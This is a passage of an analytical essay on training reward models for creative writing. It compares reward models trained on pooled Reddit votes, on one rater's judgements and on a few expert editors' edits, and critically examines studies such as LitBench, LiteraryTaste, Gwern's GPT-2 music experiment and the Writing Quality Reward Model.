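*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of pooled labels on fiction. It uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers. One user posts a premise, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same premise and labelled the one with more upvotes as preferred. This gave them 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later, with test stories averaging 550 words.

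Their best Bradley–Terry reward model chose the more upvoted story in 78% of the test pairs. Another type of reward model, which names the winner instead of scoring each story, did equally well, but its accuracy fell to 72% when it had to write out its reasoning first. The best language model not trained on the votes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Fein and colleagues reported the same figures at a conference in March 2026, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and newer models may have closed the gap. Still, a fairly small model (8 billion parameters) was able to learn a good deal about which stories this crowd will upvote.

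The accuracy ceiling for predicting one reader's choice does not apply to the 78%, because an upvote total combines many readers and much of their individual error and taste cancels out before training begins. Some labels are still close to random. The filters allow a pair with 14 upvotes for one story and 10 for the other. If each of those 24 upvotes had gone to either story by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur 54% of the time. No model could predict such labels well, and they may account for part of the 22% error.

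Fein and colleagues then tested the reward model on new stories. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, to generate 64 stories for each of 40 premises, and picked the stories with the highest and lowest scores. They had 46 crowd workers in the US and the UK compare these, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting the workers' choices.

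Fein and colleagues see this as confirmation that the reward model works on new stories, though they say that the disagreement rate of about 40% leaves substantial room for improvement. The confirmation is weak because the workers preferred the worse story that often even when the choice was between the stories the reward model ranked best and worst out of 64. A developer using best-of-64 would normally compare the winner with a typical story, and its advantage would probably be smaller.

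Several differences between the two tests could explain the drop from 78%. Individual choices are harder to predict than vote totals. Stories from the same language model are probably more alike than stories by different Reddit users, and crowd workers may have different tastes from people who read the forum for fun. The study does not separate these explanations.

### What votes measure besides quality

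Upvotes depend on how many people see a story, and stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later than the loser. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

They tested these filters by training small reward models without them. One model, trained on 395,000 pairs with no correction for posting time, levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs corrected for time but not for length, reached 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. Both did worse than a model trained on the much smaller filtered set. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the test pairs had gone through the same filters, so a model that preferred longer stories would score worse on them. Still, it illustrates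 a limit of averaging, since even a million pairs did not cancel a bias shared across the votes.

Filters can only correct for influences that someone has thought to measure. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs to find out what else distinguished the winners, which often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. One winning story was about a tyrant queen who overcame her opponents with absurd politeness. The losers were often dry or confusing, but they didn't typically have grammatical mistakes. One science-fiction story had too many characters to follow. These are real virtues and faults, but they are the ones that matter most in a very short story on a busy forum. A quiet story whose effect builds slowly might do badly there and well in a magazine.

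Fein and colleagues cite Kassaeyan (2016), which found that social motives such as altruism and the wish to express one's individuality also influence whether people upvote. According to other sources they cite, Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and Fein and colleagues describe their labels as the consensus preferences of these groups.

Finally, a reader who upvotes one story may never have opened the other, whereas a rater judging a preference pair has to read both. Some voters also have a stake in the result, since people who write for the forum can vote on their rivals' stories. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count sometimes gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences. This is probably a bigger concern with public votes than with hired raters, who have little to gain from misreporting.

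### Whether better raters would solve the problem

A developer who dislikes the crowd's taste could still pool labels but choose different raters. The developer would hire professional editors or literary scouts, collect many of their judgements and train one reward model on all of them. Developers of image generators have already had considerable success with models that predict people's aesthetic ratings. Sales, literary prizes and reviews could provide further labels.

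A developer can train on pooled labels without believing in one perfect taste. Readers largely agree on the difference between good prose and dreadful prose, so a model that still writes a lot of dreadful prose can learn much from any competent group of editors. Readers disagree more about the finer points. To allow for this, the developer can avoid optimising too hard for the pooled score and let readers describe the style they want in their requests.

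The opposing argument is that a model trained on the averaged judgements of several editors still learns a compromise, though a different one from the crowd's, and that only training on one person's judgements avoids this. An editor who loves Cormac McCarthy and one who loves Hilary Mantel might together train a model to write something that neither would publish.

The essayist Gwern similarly complains in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* (2024) that research on "preference learning" hardly ever involves learning anyone's preferences, only predicting mass popularity, and that researchers who notice disagreement tend to dismiss it as noise. Gwern's example is the paper that introduced DPO, a popular method for training language models on preference pairs. People in that study disagreed about simple summaries up to 35% of the time. By Gwern's account, the researchers took this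 as a reason to let language models stand in for human judges, when it should have made them question the idea of a single human preference. Gwern accepts that popular taste has a place but objects to models that can produce nothing else.

How well a pooled score predicts one reader's taste depends on how much readers' tastes overlap. Suppose a reader's ratings of the same texts on two different days correlate at 0.7, and the pooled score measures the group's common taste perfectly. If two readers' ratings correlate at 0.40, the pooled score correlates with this reader's stable taste at √(0.40/0.70), or 0.76. If a developer then generates 10,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest pooled score, and scores follow a normal distribution, the reader will on average like that draft about as much as one they would rank in the top 1 in 550. If two readers' ratings correlate at only 0.14, the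 pooled score's correlation with the reader's taste falls to 0.45, and they get a draft they would rank in the top 1 in 23.

A pooled score from a like-minded group is very useful to its members, so the higher agreement among the experts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues is a reason to hire editors. But even in such a group, a search through 10,000 drafts gives the individual reader one that ranks only 1 in 550 by their own taste. That loss would remain even if pooled labels ranked texts perfectly by average enjoyment, and readers who don't share the editors' taste would lose more.

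Pooling professionals' choices does not always produce a clear verdict. For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) collected 11,012 choices from 678 people in creative jobs, who compared language models' marketing ideas. The best and worst models were only 0.45 points apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the best would beat the worst 61% of the time. No model led across all brands and types of request. The models may have been about equally good, but strong and conflicting tastes among the raters could have produced the same narrow spread. The study tested marketing ideas, so its results may not apply to stories.

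## Reward models trained on one person's judgements

A developer can avoid a compromise between tastes by training the reward model on one person's labels. In the earlier example of three stories, a reader who loves the spare, ironic story ranks it first and the competent story in between second, so a model of that reader's choices scores the stories in the same order.

One person's labels also follow a single standard. If two labels seem to conflict, the rater has made an error, changed their mind or noticed something in the texts that the developer missed, and the developer can ask which. The model can learn the rater's personal taste, which a model trained on pooled labels discards, so its maximum possible accuracy is higher.

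A reward model may apply a person's taste more consistently than the person does. An editor's judgement can get worse late in a long day of reading submissions, whereas a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. Psychologists tested this idea on human judges decades before anyone trained a reward model on text.

### When a model of a judge beats the judge

The psychologists called the method bootstrapping, which means something unrelated in statistics. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2020) defines it as inferring an expert's rules from the expert's predictions and the information used to make them. The resulting model is less flexible than the expert, but it applies the rules the same way every time.

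*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each psychologist rated 861 patients from a profile of 11 personality-test scores. Goldberg modelled each psychologist with the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced their ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings and 0.31 for the models' predictions. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built the models on only 86 patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

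The explanation is that imitating a judge removes the judge's random errors but also any insight that the model is too simple to reproduce. Let m be the model's correlation with the truth, and s the correlation between the model's predictions and the judge's actual ratings. Then

judge's correlation with the truth = m × s + missed insight

The model therefore beats the judge when m × (1 − s) is greater than the missed insight. For the typical psychologist, m was 0.31 and s was 0.77, so the judge lost about 0.07 by departing from the model, and the missed insight added back only about 0.05.

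Judgements of writing can't be checked against a correct answer, as a doctor's judgement can be checked against a confirmed diagnosis. The nearest equivalent is the rater's stable taste, meaning what they would choose most often if they judged the same pair of texts on many days. If a rater departs from their stable taste at random, and is equally likely to do so on every pair, then a model that predicts their choices more often than they repeat them also matches their stable taste more often than they do on any one day. For example, a rater who departs from their stable taste on 11% of pairs will repeat about 80% of their choices. A model that predicts more of their choices than that must match their stable taste on more than 89% of pairs. A developer can make this comparison only by having the rater judge some pairs twice.

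The success of bootstrapping may depend less on the judge's skill than it seems. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared models of judges with models that used random weights. Dawes fixed only the sign of each random weight in advance, so that good test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

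| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by university teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse under a hidden formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

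The random models did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than either. Exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same information give similar rankings. Even if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Likewise, two readers who both like imagery and suspense, but in different proportions, will agree about most stories. Modelling a single rater helps more when readers have opposite tastes, for example when one loves long sentences and another can't bear them.

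The models in the old experiments also had an easier task than a reward model does, because people had already described each patient or student with a few meaningful numbers. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding such information but bad at combining it. A reward model receives raw text, so it has to choose and code the information as well as combine it.

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined 35 studies and found that models beat judges overall. The advantage was greater in studies that checked predictions against objective outcomes, such as bankruptcies, than in those that used subjective ones, such as a physician's opinion. Literary judgement is subjective, so these results are encouraging for single-rater reward models but don't establish that one would beat its rater.

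Goldberg's data also support pooling judgements. The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model of one psychologist. The best individual model reached 0.43, but nobody could have identified it without knowing the diagnoses. Models of psychologists who usually agreed with the average did about as well as the average, while models of those who disagreed did either much better or much worse. A developer who wants generally good writing takes a similar risk by hiring one editor with unusual taste. A developer who wants that editor's taste in particular has no reason to aim for the average.

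### Gwern Branwen's experiment

Between November 2019 and January 2020, Gwern Branwen, the essayist who complained that preference learning ignores individual preferences, had tried to train a reward model on one person's judgements. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the attempt. Gwern was the only rater and used the code OpenAI had released with Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. The writing model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, tiny by today's standards.

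Gwern started with poetry but gave it up after a few rounds. The poems took too long to judge, and many imitated modern free verse, so their quality depended mostly on whether they made sense. Each one failed to make sense in its own way, and Gwern doubted that a reward model could learn to recognise such failures from a list of winners and losers.

The rest of the experiment used folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents a melody as plain text. Gwern listened to about ten seconds of each of two tunes and chose one or declared a tie, and needed a break after an hour, or about 200 pairs. In each round, Gwern trained the reward model on all the ratings so far, trained GPT-2 against it for up to a day, and then rated some of GPT-2's new tunes. After about 23 rounds and more than 40 hours of listening, the software had counted 7,429 rated pairs, which is somewhat too high because it counted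 each tie twice.

One early failure came from a rule in OpenAI's code, not from the rater's taste. The rule gave a score of −1 to any text without a full stop in the right place. That made sense for English prose, but tunes in ABC notation rarely contain full stops, so every tune got the same score until Gwern found the rule and removed it.

The reward model's weaknesses were harder to fix. Runs kept ending with GPT-2 repeating a note or a short phrase, because the reward model gave these tunes high scores. One of them, "CreamPot", is almost entirely the note C. Gwern marked such tunes as losers and wrote a script to reject similar ones automatically, but in the next run GPT-2 would produce another repetitive pattern that scored well. A day of computing might reveal only one new flaw. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model changed how the collapse happened but did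 not prevent it.

Gwern stopped the last run before it collapsed and ran a blind test comparing the tuned model's tunes with tunes from the same kind of GPT-2 model, trained on folk music but without the reward model. Gwern heard up to 20 seconds of each tune, with a script hiding which model it came from, and preferred the tuned model's tune in 93 of 210 pairs (44%, not the 46% given on the page). If the two models had been equally good, a result at least this far from an even split would have occurred about one time in nine. The test therefore doesn't show that training with the reward model made the tunes worse, but it does make a large improvement very unlikely.

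The comparison was slightly confounded because Gwern generated the two sets of tunes with different settings for how randomly the model picks each next symbol. The rater was still a sound choice of judge, because a single-rater reward model is supposed to lead to output that its rater likes. This reward model failed to do that.

Gwern mainly blamed a shortage of ratings, since some of OpenAI's tasks had used up to 60,000. The pairs may also have been less informative than OpenAI's. OpenAI's raters compared different continuations of the same opening, so the texts had much in common and a rater's choice was easier to trace to a particular difference. Gwern compared unrelated tunes. The automatic labels for broken and repetitive tunes may also have done harm, because they made up 71% of the final 25,508 pairs and the reward model may have learned mostly to detect faulty notation. Gwern also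 suspected the model was memorising which tunes had won without learning what made them good.

The experiment is weak evidence about writing today because it used music and a small model that had learned little about what it produced. For poetry, Gwern later suggested fine-tuning a much stronger model on a small collection of good poems, and collecting ratings only if that failed.

### Sixty readers and their personal models

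Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, tested personal reward models on literature. They hired 60 people through the freelancing site Upwork and paid each $100 for two to five hours' work. Each person filled in a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then read 100 pairs of roughly 150-word passages and chose the passage they preferred from each pair. Three people judged each of the 2,000 pairs.

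The passages came from old novels, recent fiction, poems, workshop stories and the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. In 600 of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 wrote one of the passages. Only six of the 60 readers preferred the human-written passages overall.

The readers agreed little about which passage was better. Their average kappa was 0.14, and it ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 across groups of three. Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation on that reader's 100 choices. The most accurate method, fine-tuning a small language model with the Bradley–Terry loss, predicted 75.8% of a reader's choices but only 67.7% of the majority choices of the three readers.

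Chung and colleagues conclude that personal preferences are easier to model than collective ones. The 75.8% accuracy reported for personal models would be impressive if taken at face value. Agreement between raters, a kappa of 0.14, limits a pooled model to 69% accuracy, so a personal model could exceed that only by learning personal taste.

### Why the personal models' advantage is not secure

Chung and colleagues fine-tuned the model for ten passes, or epochs, through the training data, tested it after each one, and kept the best test accuracy. This inflates the accuracy, because some of the ten results will be higher by luck. It inflates the personal results far more, because each personal test had about 10 pairs, compared with about 200 in each test on majority choices.

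If ten people guess at random, the luckiest will get 74% right on average on a test of 10 pairs, but only 55% on a test of 200. The ten epochs are versions of the same model, so their results are not independent and the real inflation is smaller, but it could still explain the gap. If the ten epochs were equivalent to only three independent tries, a personal model with a true accuracy of 63% would appear to reach about 76%, while the result for majority choices would rise by only about 3 points.

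The other methods support this explanation. The table gives their accuracy in predicting one reader's choices.

| Method | Accuracy | Best epoch chosen on the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 75.8% | yes |
| Neural network on numerical summaries of the texts | 71% | yes |
| Logistic regression on the same summaries | 62% | no |
| Large language model given a written profile of the reader | 61% | no |
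| Large language model given five of the reader's choices | about 56% | no |
| Decision tree on the same summaries | 55% | no |

The two methods whose best epoch was chosen on the test pairs scored well above the rest. They are also the most flexible, so some of the lead may be real. But the neural network's 9-point lead over logistic regression almost disappeared when both predicted majority choices on the larger tests. Chung and colleagues suggest that collective preferences are too complex for the neural network to show an advantage, though inflated scores on the small tests would produce the same pattern.

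A fairer comparison would test whether a reader's own labels predict that reader's choices better than other people's labels do. The study's closest approximation to predicting from other people's labels is a logistic regression with weights shared by all readers, plus a small adjustment based on each reader's survey answers. It predicted 63.4% of the choices of readers who were not in its training data, while the personal logistic regressions, which had 90 of the reader's own choices, predicted 62.4%. The shared model's stopping point also depended on test results, but those covered hundreds of choices, so the model can't have gained much. It may also have benefited from other people's choices on the same pairs, which were probably in its training data. Even so, the result suggests that most of what a personal model predicts can be predicted from tastes that readers share, such as the general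 liking for AI-written passages.

*LiteraryTaste* therefore shows that readers disagree, but not that personal models predict their choices better than pooled models could. Repeating the analysis with the epoch chosen on separate pairs would help settle the question.

### What readers say they like

In *LiteraryTaste*, survey answers did little to help predict what people chose, which makes them a weak substitute for labels, though they are easier to collect. Chung and colleagues trained one fine-tuned model on everyone's choices and survey answers together. It predicted 54% of choices by readers in its training data, barely better than guessing.

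Giving the survey answers to a large language model worked better. OpenAI's o4-mini predicted 61% of a reader's choices from their survey answers and demographic details alone, as many as it did from a profile based on 90 choices. The survey may have contributed little to this result, because even without any information about the readers, o4-mini predicted majority choices about as well as the fine-tuned model did.

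The labels did show some differences that a survey might miss. Chung and colleagues measured how strongly each reader's choices depended on 13 traits, such as suspense, sensory imagery and dialogue. Most readers had mild preferences, but one favoured dialogue far more strongly than anyone else. A single-rater model should be most useful to such readers, because a pooled model fits their preferences worst.

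### How many labels one rater must give

The number of labels one person must give depends on how much the model has to learn from them. According to Dawes, a standard regression needs 15 to 20 cases per input before its fitted weights beat equal weights. With 11 inputs, as in Goldberg's study, that would be 165 to 220 cases. The numerical summary of a passage typically contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so no one could label enough pairs to satisfy this rule. A reward model can learn from fewer labels only because it learned from earlier training on text which differences between texts tend to matter.

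The accuracy of Chung and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept rising as the number of labels grew from 15 to 90. Logistic regression also improved, and its results didn't depend on choosing a best epoch. So 90 labels are probably too few for a good personal model, but the study doesn't show how many would be enough. Chung and colleagues also suggest that 15 labels are enough for decent performance, because their fine-tuned models reached about 70% accuracy with that many. This evidence is weaker, because the luckiest of ten random guessers would do better than that on tests of this size.

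The rater must also supply labels for testing. If a model correctly predicts 70% of the rater's choices on 100 test pairs, the margin of error is about 9 points. With 400 pairs, it is 4.5 points. To tell whether a single-rater model beats a pooled one by 5 points, a developer will need several hundred test labels, plus some repeated pairs to measure the rater's consistency.

Collecting one person's judgements takes a lot of reading. At the pace of the *LiteraryTaste* readers, who also had a survey to fill in, 1,000 pairs of short passages would take 20 to 50 hours. A thousand pairs of 550-word stories, the average length in LitBench's test set, would take about 73 hours at 250 words a minute. One dedicated editor could read that much in a few weeks, but ordinary chatbot users won't.

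More labels per person are available for summaries. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a dataset of Reddit summaries in which 40 raters each judged about 3,750 pairs. The study was about learning from scarce feedback, so it trained on only 100 or 150 of each rater's pairs, and on 50 for raters who were new to the model. The full dataset would be good for measuring how a single-rater model improves over its first thousand or more labels, though summaries leave less room for taste than stories do.

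### Learning from a few examples

Recent methods try to reduce the data they need from each person by using information from other sources. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that all people respond to the same features of a text and differ only in how much weight they give each one. The model then only has to infer a new person's weights, which it does from a few of their choices included in its input. This works only if the shared features include the ones that the person cares about. For example, a reader who likes unreliable narrators will be hard to model if no feature represents that kind of narrator.

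*PerSPL* (2026) trains a model on a person's few choices, uses it to estimate which of two unlabelled texts they would prefer, and then trains it on those estimates as well as the real choices. In the paper's main tests on four benchmarks, this gave a higher average accuracy than seven other methods. Two of the benchmarks contained real users' choices, one between Reddit summaries and the other between chatbot answers. The estimates can extend a pattern in the person's choices, but they contain no new information about the person. If the model is wrong about the person's taste, training on its estimates may reinforce the mistake.

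Reward models can also use a person's own writing. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to compare a new text with one or a few samples by a particular author. In the training pairs, the preferred text was usually another piece by the same author, or one of the samples with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected text was by someone else or by a language model, sometimes one imitating the author. The model did as well as much larger ones on authors who were not in its training data. But it measures resemblance to the author's style, and someone who writes plain, brisk emails may love to read ornate novels.

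*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also uses no preference labels. Its model ranks 64 drafts using a profile of content associated with the user, and it matched the best method that learned from the user's labelled choices. However, the study scored the chosen drafts by how many words they shared with a reference text, so it doesn't show that the users would have liked them.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that the best judge of personalised text is the person it is for. In the study, trained annotators rated how well answers suited particular users and agreed only moderately with one another. Several small reward models trained to predict these ratings correlated with them at only about 0.3, roughly the same as strong general models such as GPT-5.4. The paper suggests that future work may need reward models specific to each user. Its results don't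 test that idea, because the models predicted the annotators' ratings, not the users' own.

### Blind spots and changing taste

A reward model trained on one person's judgements also learns that person's blind spots. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges misunderstand what a piece of information is worth, a model of their judgements will reproduce their mistake. A model trained on several raters' judgements can at least cancel out mistakes that only one rater makes. If a sole rater never notices anachronisms in historical fiction, such as misplaced wristwatches, nothing in the labels discourages them, and the writing model may produce many of them.

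The model also can't learn about anything the rater didn't see or hear. The *LiteraryTaste* passages were too short to reveal whether a reader likes slow plots or unhappy endings. Gwern judged most tunes by their first ten seconds, on the reasonable assumption that a bad opening rarely leads to a great tune, but this gave the reward model little information about how a tune should end.

Consistency becomes a disadvantage when the rater's taste changes. A person who enjoys a writing model's unusual metaphors in January may be sick of them by June, after reading several hundred, but the reward model will go on rewarding them. *LiteraryTaste* reports no repeated judgements, so it gives no estimate of how quickly literary taste changes. A developer could have the rater judge some old pairs again every few months and replace the labels the rater no longer agrees with, but this would add work for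 someone who already has too many pairs to read.

A single-rater model also predicts other people's taste poorly. If two readers agree on 57% of pairs, as in *LiteraryTaste*, a model that reproduced one reader's choices perfectly would match the other's only 57% of the time. A model trained on pooled judgements could do better. Training on one person therefore makes most sense when the text is for that person, or when the developer has a good reason to apply that person's taste to everyone.

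## Reward models trained on a few experts' judgements

A reward model trained on one person's labels learns that person's blind spots. A small panel of trained writers offers some protection, since one may notice a fault that another overlooks, and they may still agree enough about good writing to avoid the compromises of a larger crowd. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) took this approach with their Writing Quality Reward Model in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. Their training set was 1,000 paragraphs from a collection of 1,282, written by language models and edited by trained writers. They counted every edited version as better than its original.

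### Edits as preference labels

When a rater chooses between two AI drafts, both may have the same faults, and they may differ in so many ways that it's unclear why the rater chose one. An edit gives a more precise preference pair, because the original and the edited version differ only where the editor saw a problem.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested similar pairs, using answers to questions about documents instead of creative writing. Annotators marked the passages they disliked in a language model's answers, and the model rewrote those passages one at a time. In head-to-head comparisons, a model trained on the before-and-after pairs earned an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for one trained on ordinary choices between two answers. At that gap, the first model's answers should win about 73% of the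 time. Marking passages and choosing an answer took annotators only 9% longer than choosing alone. But CH-Wang and colleagues warn that a revision may not be an improvement, for example if a half-revised answer mixes two styles.

The Writing Quality Reward Model uses edits from an earlier study, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). Eighteen writers, who all had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing, edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. (The 2025 paper gives 1,282 paragraphs for the same collection and doesn't explain the difference.) Most of the paragraphs were literary fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and labelled each with a category such as "cliché" or "purple prose". Five of the 18 writers edited 57% of the paragraphs, so the labels depend heavily on those five.

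The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One writer's median score for unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers rescaled each writer's scores to the same average and spread. This removes differences in how generously the writers scored, but it would also remove a real difference in quality if one writer happened to get better paragraphs.

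### How far the editors agreed

Most paragraphs had only one editor, so most of the training data contain no disagreement. To find out how much editors differ, the researchers gave three of them the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph on average, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The passages they marked overlapped by 57% on average, but only by 23% when the category also had to match. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and editors who mark large parts of a paragraph will overlap by accident.

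Editors can agree that a phrase is bad and still fix it differently. All three editors objected to a phrase about "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One replaced it with a plain sentence, "The numbers stared back". Another wrote a new image of the numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height". The third deleted the phrase. A reward model can learn from these edits that the original phrase was a mistake, but not which fix is best, because the labels don't include comparisons between the editors' versions.

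The same study tested whether other experts see the edits as improvements. Twelve of the editors ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the AI original, one with a writer's edits, and one with a language model's edits. They did not know how each version had been made, and nobody judged a paragraph they had worked on. The writer's version came first in 65% of the 600 rankings, and the original came last in 60%. These figures and the average ranks imply that judges placed the writer's version above the original between 76% and 85% of the time. The label "edited is better" therefore holds in most rankings, but in roughly one in five the expert preferred the original.

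Three judges ranked each set, and their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.505, where 1 means identical rankings. The paper calls this moderate, but three people ranking at random would average 0.33. If W was calculated for each set of three judges, 0.505 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.26 between two judges' rankings ((3 × 0.505 − 1) / 2), slightly lower than the 0.31 between the readers of 1961. The average ranks imply about the same correlation for judges who shared a general preference for edited text but had no common view of which paragraphs the editing had improved. So these experts agreed that editing helps, but there is little sign that they agreed on which paragraphs it had helped.

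### Three ways to train on an edit

One paragraph in the collection, about someone waiting in a car during a storm, had a rescaled score of 3.3 before editing and 7.0 after. Chakrabarty and colleagues could train a reward model on this example in three ways.

In pairwise training, the model receives both versions of a paragraph and learns to pick the edited one. Each pair appears in both orders, so the model can't succeed by always choosing the second paragraph. In scalar training, it receives one version at a time and learns to predict the editor's score. The loss is the square of the error, so if the model predicted 5.3 for the unedited paragraph, which the editor scored 3.3, the loss would be 4. Combined training uses both tasks, so each of the 1,000 edited paragraphs set aside for training gives four examples, for a total of 4,000.

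Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, the scores from scalar training are on the same scale that editors used to rate every paragraph, so a developer can compare the score of a travel article with that of a short story. But the model's input is only the paragraph, not the request, so it can't lower a text's score for ignoring the instructions.

The most accurate version applied combined training to ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small language model that can analyse text but not write it. It averaged 74.3% on the paper's benchmark, against 73.4% for scalar training and 67.7% for pairwise training. The model therefore seems to have learned more from the editors' scores than from the bare labels. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, reached only 60.6% with combined training. Its best result, 70.2%, came from pairwise training on data that included reasons Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for each label.

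### The benchmark, part by part

The average of 74.3% combines five very different tests. The table compares the reward model with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that was not trained to judge quality.

| Test set | Texts compared | Source of the label | Reward model | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | paragraph by an acclaimed author, AI imitation | assumption that the author's is better | 99.8% | 100.0% |
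| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* story, three AI stories on the same premise | three experts | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| LAMP-test | AI paragraph, unedited and with human or AI edits | three writers | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | paragraph by an acclaimed author, student's imitation | assumption that the author's is better | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | two AI answers to a creative request | crowd votes | 51.0% | 48.4% |
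| Average | | | 74.3% | 65.0% |

Synthetic Mirror tests little more than whether a model can tell human prose from AI prose. Without it, the reward model's average falls to about 68% and the detector's to 56%. Language models without special training can still do badly on Synthetic Mirror. GPT-4o chose the acclaimed author's paragraph only 7.5% of the time, so a developer who used it as a judge would reward the style that the editors tried to remove.

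Art or Artifice has real expert judgements, but on only 72 different pairs of stories from 12 premises. Each premise has one human story and three AI stories, so half of the pairs include the human story. If the reward model got all of those right, it was right on only about 61% of the 36 pairs that compare two AI stories, which could easily be luck.

The LAMP-test pairs come from the editors' ranking study. Always ranking the human edit first and the original last, without reading the text, would have matched 72% to 75% of the individual judges' comparisons. The reward model, which had only the text, matched 72.6% of the majority's choices. This is a real achievement, but the model could have done it just by recognising which version had been edited.

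Style Mimic is the paper's best evidence that the reward model does more than detect AI text. People wrote both paragraphs in each pair, so an AI detector should do no better than chance, and Pangram didn't. The reward model's 67.3% is clearly better than chance, even with only 150 different pairs. But nobody judged these pairs; they were labelled on the assumption that a prize-winning author's paragraph is always better than a student's imitation of it. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did equally well (68.7% and 67.5%) without training on the edits, perhaps because their training data included some of the famous originals. Versions of Llama trained on the same edits scored between 36% and 54%, so training on the edits doesn't reliably teach a model to make this distinction.

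### The trial with nine writers

A better test is whether experts prefer the texts that the reward model scores highest. Chakrabarty and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to generate 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Models fine-tuned on the writers' edits then produced 20 revisions of each draft. The reward model scored the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that scored lower than the draft. Nine writers ranked the first draft, a random revision and the highest-scoring revision, with three writers judging each set.

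The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. So revising a draft helped a little, and picking the highest-scoring of 20 revisions instead of a random one helped about three times as much. The random revision had already passed the reward model's first filter, so a truly random one might have done worse.

In one set, a narrator remembers giving a first novel to their father. The draft, which scored 3.30, ends by comparing the father's belief to a compass that keeps "gently reminding me of where I've been". The best revision, which scored 6.84, is much shorter and ends "I swear I can still hear him now." The writers ranked it first and the random revision (4.43) second.

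Overall, the writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of comparisons. Agreement depended on the difference between the scores:

| Difference in score | Chance that a writer prefers the higher-scoring text |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points or less | 55% |
| more than 3 points | 80% |

The size of a score gap is therefore informative, as it should be in a good reward model. But the best few of 20 revisions will often have similar scores, and choosing between them by score is not much better than choosing at random.

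How good 66% is depends on how often the nine writers agreed with one another, which the paper doesn't report. Rankings like those in the earlier study imply that two judges agree on roughly 60% of pairs. If the nine writers agreed about that often, the highest accuracy a model could reach would be a little over 70%, and the reward model would already be close to it.

### Quality, AI mannerisms or a shared schooling

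A reward model trained on edited AI text could do well by learning what editors remove. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* lists many features it could pick up on. The word "unspoken", for example, appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs but was rare in the human-written ones. When the researchers applied the edits to test paragraphs one at a time, the reward model's median score rose by about 0.2 points with each edit, though its training data contained no half-edited paragraphs. This shows that the model learned to detect small changes as well as whether a paragraph had been edited, but each edit may simply have removed another AI mannerism.

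This may not matter to someone who wants to improve AI drafts, because most of the writers think those drafts are better without mannerisms, and the nine writers' rankings suggest that the model can help remove them. It matters more to a developer who wants to use the scores to compare good human writers, or to train a writing model until the familiar mannerisms are gone.

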